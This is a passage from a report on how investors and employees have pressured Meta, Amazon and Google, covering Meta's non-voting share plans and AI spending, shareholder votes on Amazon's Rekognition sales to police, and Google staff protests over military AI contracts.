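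| Metaverse spending of no more than $5 billion a year | Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion, up from $13.7 billion in 2022 |

Meta therefore met Altimeter's request on staff, partly met the one on capital spending and ignored the one on the metaverse. Its free cash flow in 2023 was about $43 billion, slightly more than Altimeter had hoped for, though a recovery in advertising also helped.

Altimeter's role in this is hard to judge. A month before the letter, Zuckerberg told staff that Meta would freeze hiring and restructure, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Shareholder Urges Job Cuts, Metaverse Spending Reduction*. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also cut thousands of jobs that winter, so Meta might have done the same without the letter.

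Meta forecast a stable workforce only two weeks before it laid off 13% of its staff. Executives may have already planned the layoffs and kept them secret, since companies rarely announce layoffs early. Otherwise they changed their minds in those two weeks, and the obvious cause is the fall in the share price. Most likely, Zuckerberg already meant to cut costs, and the market's reaction made the cuts larger and faster. Altimeter's letter gave investors a specific list of demands, but there is no good evidence that it had a separate effect.

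### Investors' unease over AI spending

Three years later, investors again thought Meta was spending too much, this time on AI. After Meta reported capital spending of $19.37 billion for the third quarter of 2025, its shares fell, reducing the company's market value by $214 billion, according to the investors quoted in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. If Zuckerberg's stake was about the same as it is now, he lost roughly $29 billion on paper.

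Meta's capital spending rose 80% from a year earlier to $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company raised the bottom of its full-year forecast, making the range $135–145 billion, almost double the 2025 figure. Free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

Investors disagreed about whether this was a problem. The shares rose more than 5% on the evening of the October 2026 results, when attention was on revenue, but were down 3% by the next morning. *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the fall to the spending forecast. An analyst at S&P Global wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns.

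Meta did change other parts of its budget. It bought back $26.3 billion of its shares in 2025 but none in the four quarters to September 2026. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told shareholders in May 2026 that AI was the highest priority for the company's money, according to Barchart. Meta also said it would move money from Reality Labs to AI. The shift resembles what Altimeter asked for in 2022, but Meta presented it as a way to fund AI rather than a response to investors.

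The main difference from 2022 is probably that the business was growing. Revenue had fallen before Altimeter's letter, but it rose 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 26% again in the following year. Meta's competitors were also spending heavily, so it risked falling behind if it cut back. Zuckerberg may be right about AI, but his votes would protect the spending even if he were wrong. As Adams and Ferreira point out, any arrangement that shields visionary executives does so whether their judgement is good or bad.

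### The plan for non-voting shares returns

On 21 October 2026, Meta announced a new version of the plan it had dropped in 2017. Every shareholder would get one non-voting Class C share for each share they owned. Meta could also issue more of these shares to pay staff, buy companies and raise money without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power.

Zuckerberg and the company had different needs. In late 2025 Meta had decided it must raise outside capital for AI. Around the same time, campaigners in California proposed a one-off 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) puts Zuckerberg's potential bill at $12 billion, which he would have had to pay by selling voting shares.

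Meta's need for money did not immediately threaten Zuckerberg's control. He held 60.6% of the votes, so he would keep his majority until the total number of votes grew by about 21% (60.6 ÷ 50 ≈ 1.21). Because ordinary shares carry only one vote each, Meta would have to increase its share count by nearly half to add that many votes. According to a company filing reported by Gerut, it could raise about $700 billion before he lost his majority. It could raise less if he also sold shares for taxes and philanthropy while Meta issued more to its staff.

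Three directors negotiated the terms with Zuckerberg: Tony Xu, a friend of his who heads the delivery company DoorDash; Robert Kimmitt, a former ambassador; and Charles Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive. In August Zuckerberg asked for 20 new shares for each existing one, plus a pay package. The directors called this "excessive" and at one point discussed resigning. They eventually agreed on one new share for each existing one. Zuckerberg could sell a fifth of his new shares freely, but the rest only if he sold or converted an equal number of his voting shares. He also agreed to stay in California for eight years, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg threatened to leave California over proposed billionaire tax, Meta says*.

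The next table shows how far each version would have let Zuckerberg reduce his stake without giving up any votes. It assumes that voting and non-voting shares are worth the same and that the August request came with no limit on sales.

| Version | New shares per existing share | Stake before | Lowest stake with all votes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 plan | 2 | 15% | 5% |
| Zuckerberg's request, August 2026 | 20 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
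| Announced plan, October 2026 | 1, with four-fifths restricted | 13.4% | 12.1% |

By this measure, the announced plan was much milder than Zuckerberg's request and milder than the 2016 plan, but it was still generous. Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, reports that he could have sold about $23.8 billion of stock at once, roughly twice the possible tax bill, though the sale itself could also be taxed.

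Two union pension and benefit funds and two individual investors sued on 27 October. They claim Zuckerberg "bullied" the three directors, who in their view were not independent of him. According to the complaint, he threatened to leave California and to block any issue of new voting shares to pay for Meta's plans. The plaintiffs say the threat to leave was empty, because the tax would have applied to anyone living in the state on 1 January 2026.

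Californians rejected the tax in early November. Later that month, Meta agreed to pause the share issue while the case continues (Knauth, 2026, *Facebook-Konzern*). The trial is due in April 2027 (Dobler, 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*).

The court had already made delay likely. Meta wanted a full trial before the plan took effect on 19 January 2027, but the judge instead scheduled an early January hearing on whether to block it temporarily (Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). The same court had also blocked a share plan designed to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet services company (Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*), so Meta's lawyers had reason to expect trouble. The defeat of the tax also made a pause easier for Zuckerberg to accept, so the lawsuit may not have been the only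 reason for it.

### Why a controlling founder might respond

Meta has most reliably made concessions when Zuckerberg's legal duties to other shareholders were at stake. Shareholders could challenge both the 2016 and 2026 plans as deals that benefited a controlling shareholder, and Meta withdrew the first and paused the second. These duties do not explain the cuts of 2022–23, because nobody had a strong legal claim that Meta employed too many people or spent too much on virtual reality.

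The same duties may explain why Zuckerberg negotiated with three directors whom he could have replaced. If they had resigned in protest, he would have lost the legal protection of an independent committee's approval and given the plaintiffs useful evidence. He may also have cared what the directors thought of him, but the sources are not enough to distinguish respect from legal caution. There is also little evidence about his standing with other executives and investors. Altimeter's letter was a public rebuke from a technology investor, but Meta rejected most of its requests two days later.

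Zuckerberg has twice avoided testifying at the last moment. His testimony in 2017 would have been only his second in open court, according to Axios' *Facebook folds on stock reclassification* (2017). In July 2025 he was days away from testifying in another shareholder suit, over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. The shareholders wanted Zuckerberg and other defendants to repay $8 billion that the scandal had cost the company. One of their claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025), was that Meta had overpaid a regulator to protect him personally. The two sides settled on the second day of the trial, for $190 million according to the investors quoted by PRI.

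The timing suggests that Zuckerberg wanted to avoid testifying, but many lawsuits settle just before or during a trial, when the risk of losing is clearest. The 2025 settlement was also worth only about 2% of the claim, and the plaintiffs could probably have got more if he had been willing to pay almost anything to avoid the stand. The prospect of testimony may affect when a founder settles more than how much he concedes.

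Concern for his personal wealth could explain why Zuckerberg gave way in 2022, when he had lost more than $70 billion, but it fits poorly with 2025, when he lost perhaps $29 billion and kept going. A founder may tolerate a large loss on paper if he thinks it is temporary. In 2016 his wealth had the opposite effect, since he sought the non-voting shares so that he could turn stock into cash for philanthropy.

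A falling share price also affects Meta's staff, who received $21 billion in stock in the first nine months of 2026. If the price drops, Meta must issue more shares to give people the same pay, or risk losing them to competitors. Gerstner's letter mentioned the need to attract and retain good people, so this may have been part of the pressure in 2022. But no source shows that it was decisive, and Meta responded to that crisis by cutting staff. Paying staff in non-voting shares would avoid diluting Zuckerberg's votes, but it would not protect employees from a lower price.

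Meta could pay for its own investments in 2017 and 2022, so the need for outside finance had little influence. That changed in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, argues that the company needs sums only outside investors can provide. In principle this gives them bargaining power, since they can refuse to buy new shares or demand a lower price. Zuckerberg tried to raise the money without giving investors votes. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, makes the same point about acquisitions and hiring. The lawsuit is currently blocking the nonvoting stock, but Meta can still borrow or sell ordinary shares. It is not yet known whether investors will attach conditions to the money.

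### Did he only do what he already wanted?

Sceptics can argue that investors deserve little credit for any of the concessions, because they asked for each one at about the time Zuckerberg was ready to make it. By 2017 he no longer needed the non-voting shares, in 2022 he had already started cutting costs, and in 2026 voters had just rejected the tax that made the share plan urgent.

This is least convincing for 2017, because if the rise in the share price was the real reason, Facebook could have dropped the plan months earlier and avoided most of the legal work. It waited until five days before the trial. The 2026 plan also suggests Zuckerberg still valued the idea, though a new tax and a new need for capital could have revived his interest. The lawsuit probably stopped the plan, and the higher share price made it easier to give up.

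For 2022 the sceptics have a better case, although the sudden change in Meta's staffing forecast counts against them. Zuckerberg gave investors the staff cuts, which he had already begun to consider, but kept spending heavily on the metaverse. Investors can apparently speed up or enlarge a change that a controlling founder is willing to make. Getting him to abandon a project he believes in is harder, and neither the 2022 letter nor the 2025 sell-off achieved it.

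### Whether the same pressure could carry a safety demand

Altimeter wanted Meta to make more money for its shareholders. But a demand for safer AI would often cost money, at least at first, because longer tests or a delayed release put off revenue. The share price would therefore push Zuckerberg towards safety only if investors expected an unsafe product to cost more than the delay. Staff paid in stock and investors who supply new capital would also push him towards safety only if they expected this. Pressure for returns could make products less safe, since a general demand for fewer staff gives managers no reason to spare the people who test them.

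The law gives shareholders limited leverage. A judge who blocks a share plan protects investors from a self-interested founder but does not decide how the company should build AI. Shareholders can also bring an oversight claim if directors failed to prevent serious wrongdoing, as they alleged in the Cambridge Analytica case. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says this was the first such claim to reach trial. The case came years after the harm, and the money was meant to compensate the company, not the users.

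Governments have made safety problems more expensive for Meta than shareholders have. In the third quarter of 2026, the company recorded a $10 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety. The charge reduced operating profit from $22.9 billion to $13 billion. Costs that large give even investors who care only about returns a reason to ask for safer products. For AI, this financial argument for safety would be strongest where a regulator or court could impose a similar cost.

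Without such a threat, a safety demand is most likely to succeed if it would cost Meta little or if Zuckerberg already half agrees with it. A demand to slow down Meta's AI work would meet neither condition. In 2022 he conceded the least to investors on the metaverse, the project for which he had renamed the company, and AI now has a similar place in his plans.

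## Amazon: the campaign against selling face recognition to police

Each Amazon share carries one vote, and in 2019 the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, controlled only about 16% of the votes. Other shareholders could have outvoted him, whereas those at Alphabet and Meta could not outvote the founders. But Amazon's shareholders voted about 40 to one against a ban on selling Rekognition, the company's face recognition service, to governments. Amazon stopped police from using it a year later, during protests over a police killing. The shareholder vote did not force that change, though the investors' campaign may have made it more likely.

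### Disclosures, tests and letters

Amazon launched Rekognition in 2016 as part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing arm. The software can compare a photograph of a face with a database and return likely matches. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released emails obtained through freedom of information requests. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*, Amazon had helped the city of Orlando and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, introduce the service. The county's deputies could use a mobile app to search 300,000 faces.

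The ACLU and its allies asked Amazon to stop supplying Rekognition to governments, and investors made the same request in June 2018. As You Sow's *Letter from shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018), which 18 other investor groups signed, warned that the service could threaten privacy and hurt the share price. The same month, campaigners delivered a petition with more than 150,000 signatures, and employees wrote their own letter to Bezos, according to an ACLU timeline (2018). About 450 employees signed it. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, told staff that he felt positive about the value Rekognition gave all its customers, including police.

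In July the ACLU tested the software by building a database of 25,000 arrest photos and searching it for every member of Congress (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them, about 5%. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match, at its default of 80%. Amazon said police should use 95%, and a day later said 99%. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false matches, so the test doesn't show how the software performs when police follow Amazon's advice. But that advice was new to some users, because a 2017 guide that Amazon published with Washington County used 85%.

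Academic studies added to the pressure. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well software from three companies other than Amazon could tell a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had since reduced the gap. It also tested Amazon's software, which was wrong 31.4% of the time for darker-skinned women and 8.7% overall.

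Amazon replied that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name. That is true, and the studies do not show how often police would get a false match. But a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that bias in one task was a reason to worry about the other. O'Brien (2019) reported in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* that they called on Amazon to stop selling the software to police. The sheriff's office in Oregon defended the software, saying that a human made the final decision.

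### The fight over the 2019 ballot

Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, coordinated two proposals that investors filed in December 2018. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic religious order, asked Amazon's board to prohibit sales of face recognition to government agencies unless the board concluded from independent evidence that the technology did not contribute to "actual or potential" rights violations. The order and its co-filers managed $1.32 billion, a tiny fraction of Amazon's value. Harrington Investments asked only for an independent study of the risks to privacy, civil rights and Amazon's business.

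The filers cared about civil rights, but they made a financial case to other shareholders. *Shareholder Rebuttal to Amazon.com, Inc* (Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, 2019) argued that the controversy could lead to lawsuits, put off recruits and make customers distrust products such as the Alexa voice assistant. Amazon answered that its terms of use already banned illegal and harmful uses, and that it had received no reports of such misuse.

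Amazon tried to keep both proposals off the ballot. According to Nelson (2019), in *Amazon must allow proposals on facial recognition technology and hate speech*, the company argued that Rekognition, one of 165 AWS services, was too small to matter and that the proposals concerned ordinary business. It also said that the second proposal duplicated the first. The filers replied that one sought a prohibition and the other a disclosure. SEC staff rejected all of Amazon's arguments on 28 March 2019. Dastin and Kerber (2019) reported that Amazon took the unusual step of asking them to reconsider, and that they refused on 3 April.

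### Why a report won more votes than a ban

On 22 May the ban received 8.3 million votes in favour and 328.2 million against, according to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2019). The request for a study received 94.2 million in favour and 239.6 million against. Excluding abstentions, support was 2.5% for the ban and 28.2% for the study. Open MIC estimated that 37% of shareholders other than Bezos supported the study. Excluding the same number of Bezos's votes from the ban's total raises its support to only about 3%, so it would have failed even without them.

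The two votes are unusually comparable because the same shareholders voted on the same product at the same meeting. At least 86 million of the 94 million votes for the study came from shares that did not back the ban. Most investors who wanted to know more about the risks were evidently unwilling to tell Amazon to stop selling the technology.

One likely reason is that a shareholder can support a study without deciding whether the product is harmful. Anima, an asset manager, later backed a similar request. It thought Amazon had taken steps to guide its customers, but that shareholders would probably still benefit from an independent report. To support the ban, an investor had to believe the risks already justified giving up the revenue. Many investors also think choosing products and customers is management's job.

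The ban probably also lost some votes because of its wording. The proposal was conditional and, like the study, only advisory, but it put the burden of proof on Amazon. Almost any surveillance product could contribute to a "potential" violation, so the board could hardly have shown that Rekognition met the condition. The board told shareholders that "new technology should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse", which was an argument against the ban but no reason to oppose a study.

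### The moratorium

Shareholders voted on the issue again on 27 May 2020. None of the Rekognition proposals appears to have asked for a ban. Two proposals asked for reports on how customers used or might misuse Amazon's technology, and each won about 32% of the vote, or 40% of the outside vote, according to SOC Investment Group results that appear to be for that meeting.

On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition on 10 June, and within days Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition software to police until there was a national law governing its use.

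In its two-paragraph announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass rules. Democrats in Congress had just proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of face recognition. Amazon did not mention investors or the protests, and it did not explain the timing. In May 2021, shortly before that year's annual meeting, it extended the moratorium "until further notice", again without explanation.

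### Requests for customer due diligence

Investors kept filing proposals after the moratorium. Some now asked about customer due diligence, Amazon's checks on whether its customers use its products to violate human rights. Their proposals covered more than Rekognition, since AWS also rents computing power to police forces, intelligence agencies and foreign governments.

The table compares these requests with a report on an unrelated subject at the same meeting. The 2019 and 2021 percentages come from Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2021) and its 2019 equivalent. They exclude abstentions, which would lower them by less than one percentage point if counted.

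| Meeting | Request | Support | Unrelated request at the same meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Study of Rekognition | 28.2% | Food waste, 25.9% |
| 2020 | Customer use of certain technologies | 32.1% | Food waste, 32.1% |
| 2020 | Potential customer misuse of certain technologies | 32.0% | Food waste, 32.1% |
| 2021 | Customer due diligence | 35.3% | Packaging materials, 35.5% |
| 2021 | Customer use of certain technologies | 34.3% | Packaging materials, 35.5% |

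Support rose every year, and a proposal for an independent study of Rekognition reached 40.7%, apparently in 2022, according to PRI's *Rekognition*. Some of the increase may have been a response to the moratorium, which one investor in PRI's database called "a de facto admission that the technology can cause serious harm". But support for reports on food waste and packaging rose by about as much, so the trend seems to reflect investors' growing willingness to back disclosure requests of all kinds more than a particular worry about face recognition.

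Support for the due diligence request fell slightly in 2023, as it did for nearly every repeated proposal at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, according to Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023). The request was still among the most successful at Amazon. Open MIC blamed the decline on political attacks against socially minded investing and suspected the companies of lobbying other shareholders. The group said Amazon had not contacted it about any of the proposals the group supported. In 2025, Amazon's shareholders also rejected a proposal for stronger board oversight of AI and human rights.

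### What investors can be credited with

The timing suggests that the 2019 vote had little direct effect. Amazon kept selling to police for another year, and Jassy was still defending the practice a few months before the moratorium, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. The 2020 vote came only two weeks before the moratorium, but support had risen only from 28% to 32%, which gave Amazon little more reason to act than the 2019 vote had.

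The protests explain the timing much better than shareholder pressure does. Amazon's shareholders had no say over IBM or Microsoft, yet all three companies changed their policies within days of each other. The obvious common cause is the reaction to George Floyd's murder and the prospect of new laws. IBM's announcement probably made it harder for Amazon to do nothing.

Amazon's concession also doesn't match its shareholders' votes. It adopted a limited version of the ban that 97.5% of votes had opposed. If it had been responding to the votes, it would most naturally have published the independent study that more than a quarter of them had supported, but investors were still asking for that study years later.

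Amazon's silence about investors is weaker evidence, since companies seldom credit their critics. But even in its 2022 proxy statement, which it wrote for shareholders, Amazon attributed its Rekognition policies to discussions with customers, researchers, academics, policymakers and civil society groups, without listing investors.

The earlier campaign may still have helped. The 2020 protesters had many demands about policing, and without campaigners' two years of publicising face recognition's errors, it might not have been an obvious thing for technology companies to give up. *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, from the digital rights group Access Now, credits years of pressure from civil society groups, investors and others. The ACLU and the researchers probably deserve most of this credit, because they produced the evidence that the investors used. The investors added a formal vote,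 and the dispute over the ballot brought more press coverage.

In early 2020, before the protests, Amazon made a smaller change by tightening its legal terms to require police who used Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose this publicly. Amazon says it consulted police customers, civil society groups and "other stakeholders", who may have included investors. This change is better evidence than the moratorium that the campaign could influence Amazon without a national crisis, but it does not show how much of that influence came from investors.

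The moratorium probably cost Amazon little revenue. The company had told the SEC in 2019 that Rekognition brought in no significant revenue, and police were only some of its customers. Amazon had a reason to play down the figures, but it gave up far less than Meta would have by abandoning the metaverse. This may also explain why Amazon extended the moratorium after the protests had faded, since resuming sales would have revived the controversy for little money.

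### The policy in 2026

Amazon does not appear to have ended the moratorium, which has lasted more than six years. It said in 2024 that the policy still applied. But the policy is narrower than the original announcement implied, covering only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to look for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that the reference to criminal investigations first appeared in archived copies of Amazon's terms on 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement.

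It is unclear whether the moratorium covers federal agencies. Amazon did not answer that question in 2020. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project using Rekognition to search images and video for items such as weapons and explosives. Amazon said that the disclosure showed no breach, and pointed out that the software has many functions unrelated to faces. But when Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium applied to the FBI, Amazon referred only to "police departments". The ban that shareholders rejected in 2019 would have covered every government agency.

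The limits abroad are also in dispute. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling the service to UK police, while the company maintains that it has kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. According to leaked documents summarised in Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an Israeli military unit uploaded the photographs in early 2024 for analysis with the service. AWS responded that it could not see what customers did with its services. If so, it would struggle to carry out the checks covered by the due diligence proposals.

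Even full compliance would not keep face recognition away from American police, because most departments buy it from lesser-known companies. Congress has also not passed the rules that Amazon said it was waiting for. In September 2026, lawmakers reintroduced a bill that would require explicit congressional permission for federal biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

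## Google: the staff revolt over military AI and its later reversal

In June 2018 Google told employees that it would stop analysing drone video for the US defence department (the Pentagon). Days later it promised not to build AI for weapons. Employees had pressed for both with an open letter and about a dozen resignations. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a deal letting the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose, on the same day that about 600 employees publicly asked it not to.

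### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. The project used machine learning to find vehicles and other objects in the footage. Google won a contract that September but worked through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, which helped keep its role secret.

Word of Google's work on drone AI for the Pentagon spread among employees in late February 2018, after someone shared details on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron made the story public in March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google replied that it supplied open-source software for "non-offensive uses only" and that the software flagged images for human review. Critics answered that better image analysis could also help the military aim drone strikes.

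By early April, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The total later reached almost 4,000. The signatories asked Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Software Ethics Casebook, *April 2018 Open Letter*). They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent" (Silicon UK, *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*).

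In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning, the first known mass resignation over one of Google's business decisions. Some objected to AI in drone warfare, while others said that executives had stopped listening to staff. Google was still defending the contract. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

On 1 June Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract expire in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*. Executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) found that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

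Google then published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Employees got less than they had asked for. Work on Maven continued for another nine months, and the pledge covered weapons rather than all "warfare technology". Maven might have been acceptable under the new rules, which excluded technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Google had always said Maven was not such a technology.

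Still, the principles seem to have affected a much larger contract. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing project, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked the necessary security clearances, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, so it might have had to withdraw anyway.

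### Two explanations for the staff's success

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) offers two explanations for victories like this one. The first is a shared professional culture. AI researchers had attended the same few conferences, held similar views about responsible work and could speak to top executives. They were also experts on a new and uncertain subject, so managers could not easily dismiss them as ill-informed. If this is why they succeeded, their influence should shrink as the profession grows, the subject becomes familiar and companies settle their positions, or if supporters of military work become the more united group.

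The second explanation is scarce talent. A company gives way to its workers when a dispute would harm it more than a concession, and AI specialists were hard to replace. Estimates of their number worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and even people with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers could "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand. If this explanation is right, staff should win later disputes only while demand for their skills exceeds supply. Belfield expected the supply to grow but could not tell whether demand would keep pace. He also noted two lasting weaknesses in the workers' position, that few belonged to unions and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

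The Maven case does not show which explanation is right. Losing a dozen people hardly harmed a company of Google's size, so the scarcity of talent mattered only if managers feared that many more would leave or that recruits would stay away. Employees warned about talent in their letter, which suggests they thought managers had this fear, but there is no direct evidence of what managers thought.

The concession was also fairly cheap, as Amazon's was when it stopped selling face recognition to police. Google gave up a small contract and the hope of a bigger one. Its employees also did not stop the military from using the technology. Google said its contribution was open-source software, which the Pentagon could use without Google's help.

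### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. Google has said the contract is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", according to KQED, but many employees have opposed it.

Israel had prepared for such opposition. In 2021 a lawyer at its finance ministry said that officials had considered the risk of a boycott when writing the tender, and that its terms prevented the companies from halting services (Data Center Dynamics). Ministry documents leaked later include a term that stops Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service, according to The Wire. *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that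 Israeli officials feared employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw.

The Nimbus contract made a concession like the one on Maven much harder. Maven lasted 18 months, so Google could satisfy its critics by letting the contract expire. Nimbus reportedly runs for seven years, and if the leaked terms are accurate, Google would have to break its contract with Israel to leave early. Employees had only Google's published statement of principles, which they could not enforce.

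Google also treated protesters more harshly. In 2018 Greene had hosted debates in which employees spoke for and against Maven. In April 2024, after employees held sit-ins at its offices over Nimbus, Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count. The two responses are not strictly comparable, because sit-ins disrupt offices in a way that petitions don't. But the dismissals showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for protesting.

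### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a version that had no list of excluded uses. In *Responsible AI*, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was a "global competition" for leadership in it. It argued that democracies should lead and that companies that shared their values should help support national security. Hassabis, who had once advised researchers to vote with their feet, was one of the two executives who wrote the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

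In the new version, Google still promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The company is to weigh each project's benefits against its risks. A weapons project can pass that test, whereas the old pledge ruled it out.

Google had made the pledge in a blog post and could end it the same way without breaking any binding commitment. The 2018 principles mentioned a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and Pichai had not said how anyone would hold Google to them (CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

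### The Pentagon deal of 2026

By early 2026 refusing the Pentagon had become risky. The AI company Anthropic would not drop contract terms prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

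Google was meanwhile negotiating to put Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks. On 27 April employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google would have to trust the military because it could not monitor its AI on networks cut off from the internet.

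Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, a source told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Managers had probably made up their minds before they saw the letter. The agreement says the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts quoted in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) say this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to comply. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

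The letter eventually gained about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the one against Maven. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had spent two months trying to stop the deal and had drafted limits for government contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes how colleagues and institutions failed to keep their promises under pressure. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director had also left over the Pentagon contracts.

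More resignations followed in October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, objected to Google's work with both the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, adds that Liguori spoke despite a contract that in principle barred her from ever criticising Google. She said colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

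None of this has changed the contract, though Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review (Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). Employees' views may have influenced that review, but the withdrawal came before the April letter, and Google gave up only the chance of a prize.

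### Why staff activism has weakened

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched US newspapers for political action by employees of Google and Microsoft, where staff have also protested over Israel. The search found 153 actions up to March 2025, which peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of these. Abdalla suggests that companies have learned to resist by punishing activists and signing contracts that staff pressure cannot end.

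The count measures news coverage, so editors losing interest may explain part of the decline, as Abdalla acknowledges. It also does not measure how often employees got what they wanted. Abdalla's claim that successes have become rarer rests mainly on well-known examples, and he openly wants activists to be more effective.

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, described changes that fit his account. She told Fortune that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. News of Maven had first spread on one of Google's internal mailing lists. By contrast, a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many employees in 2026 did not know about the Pentagon deal or the letter opposing it. Laura Nolan also said that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers.

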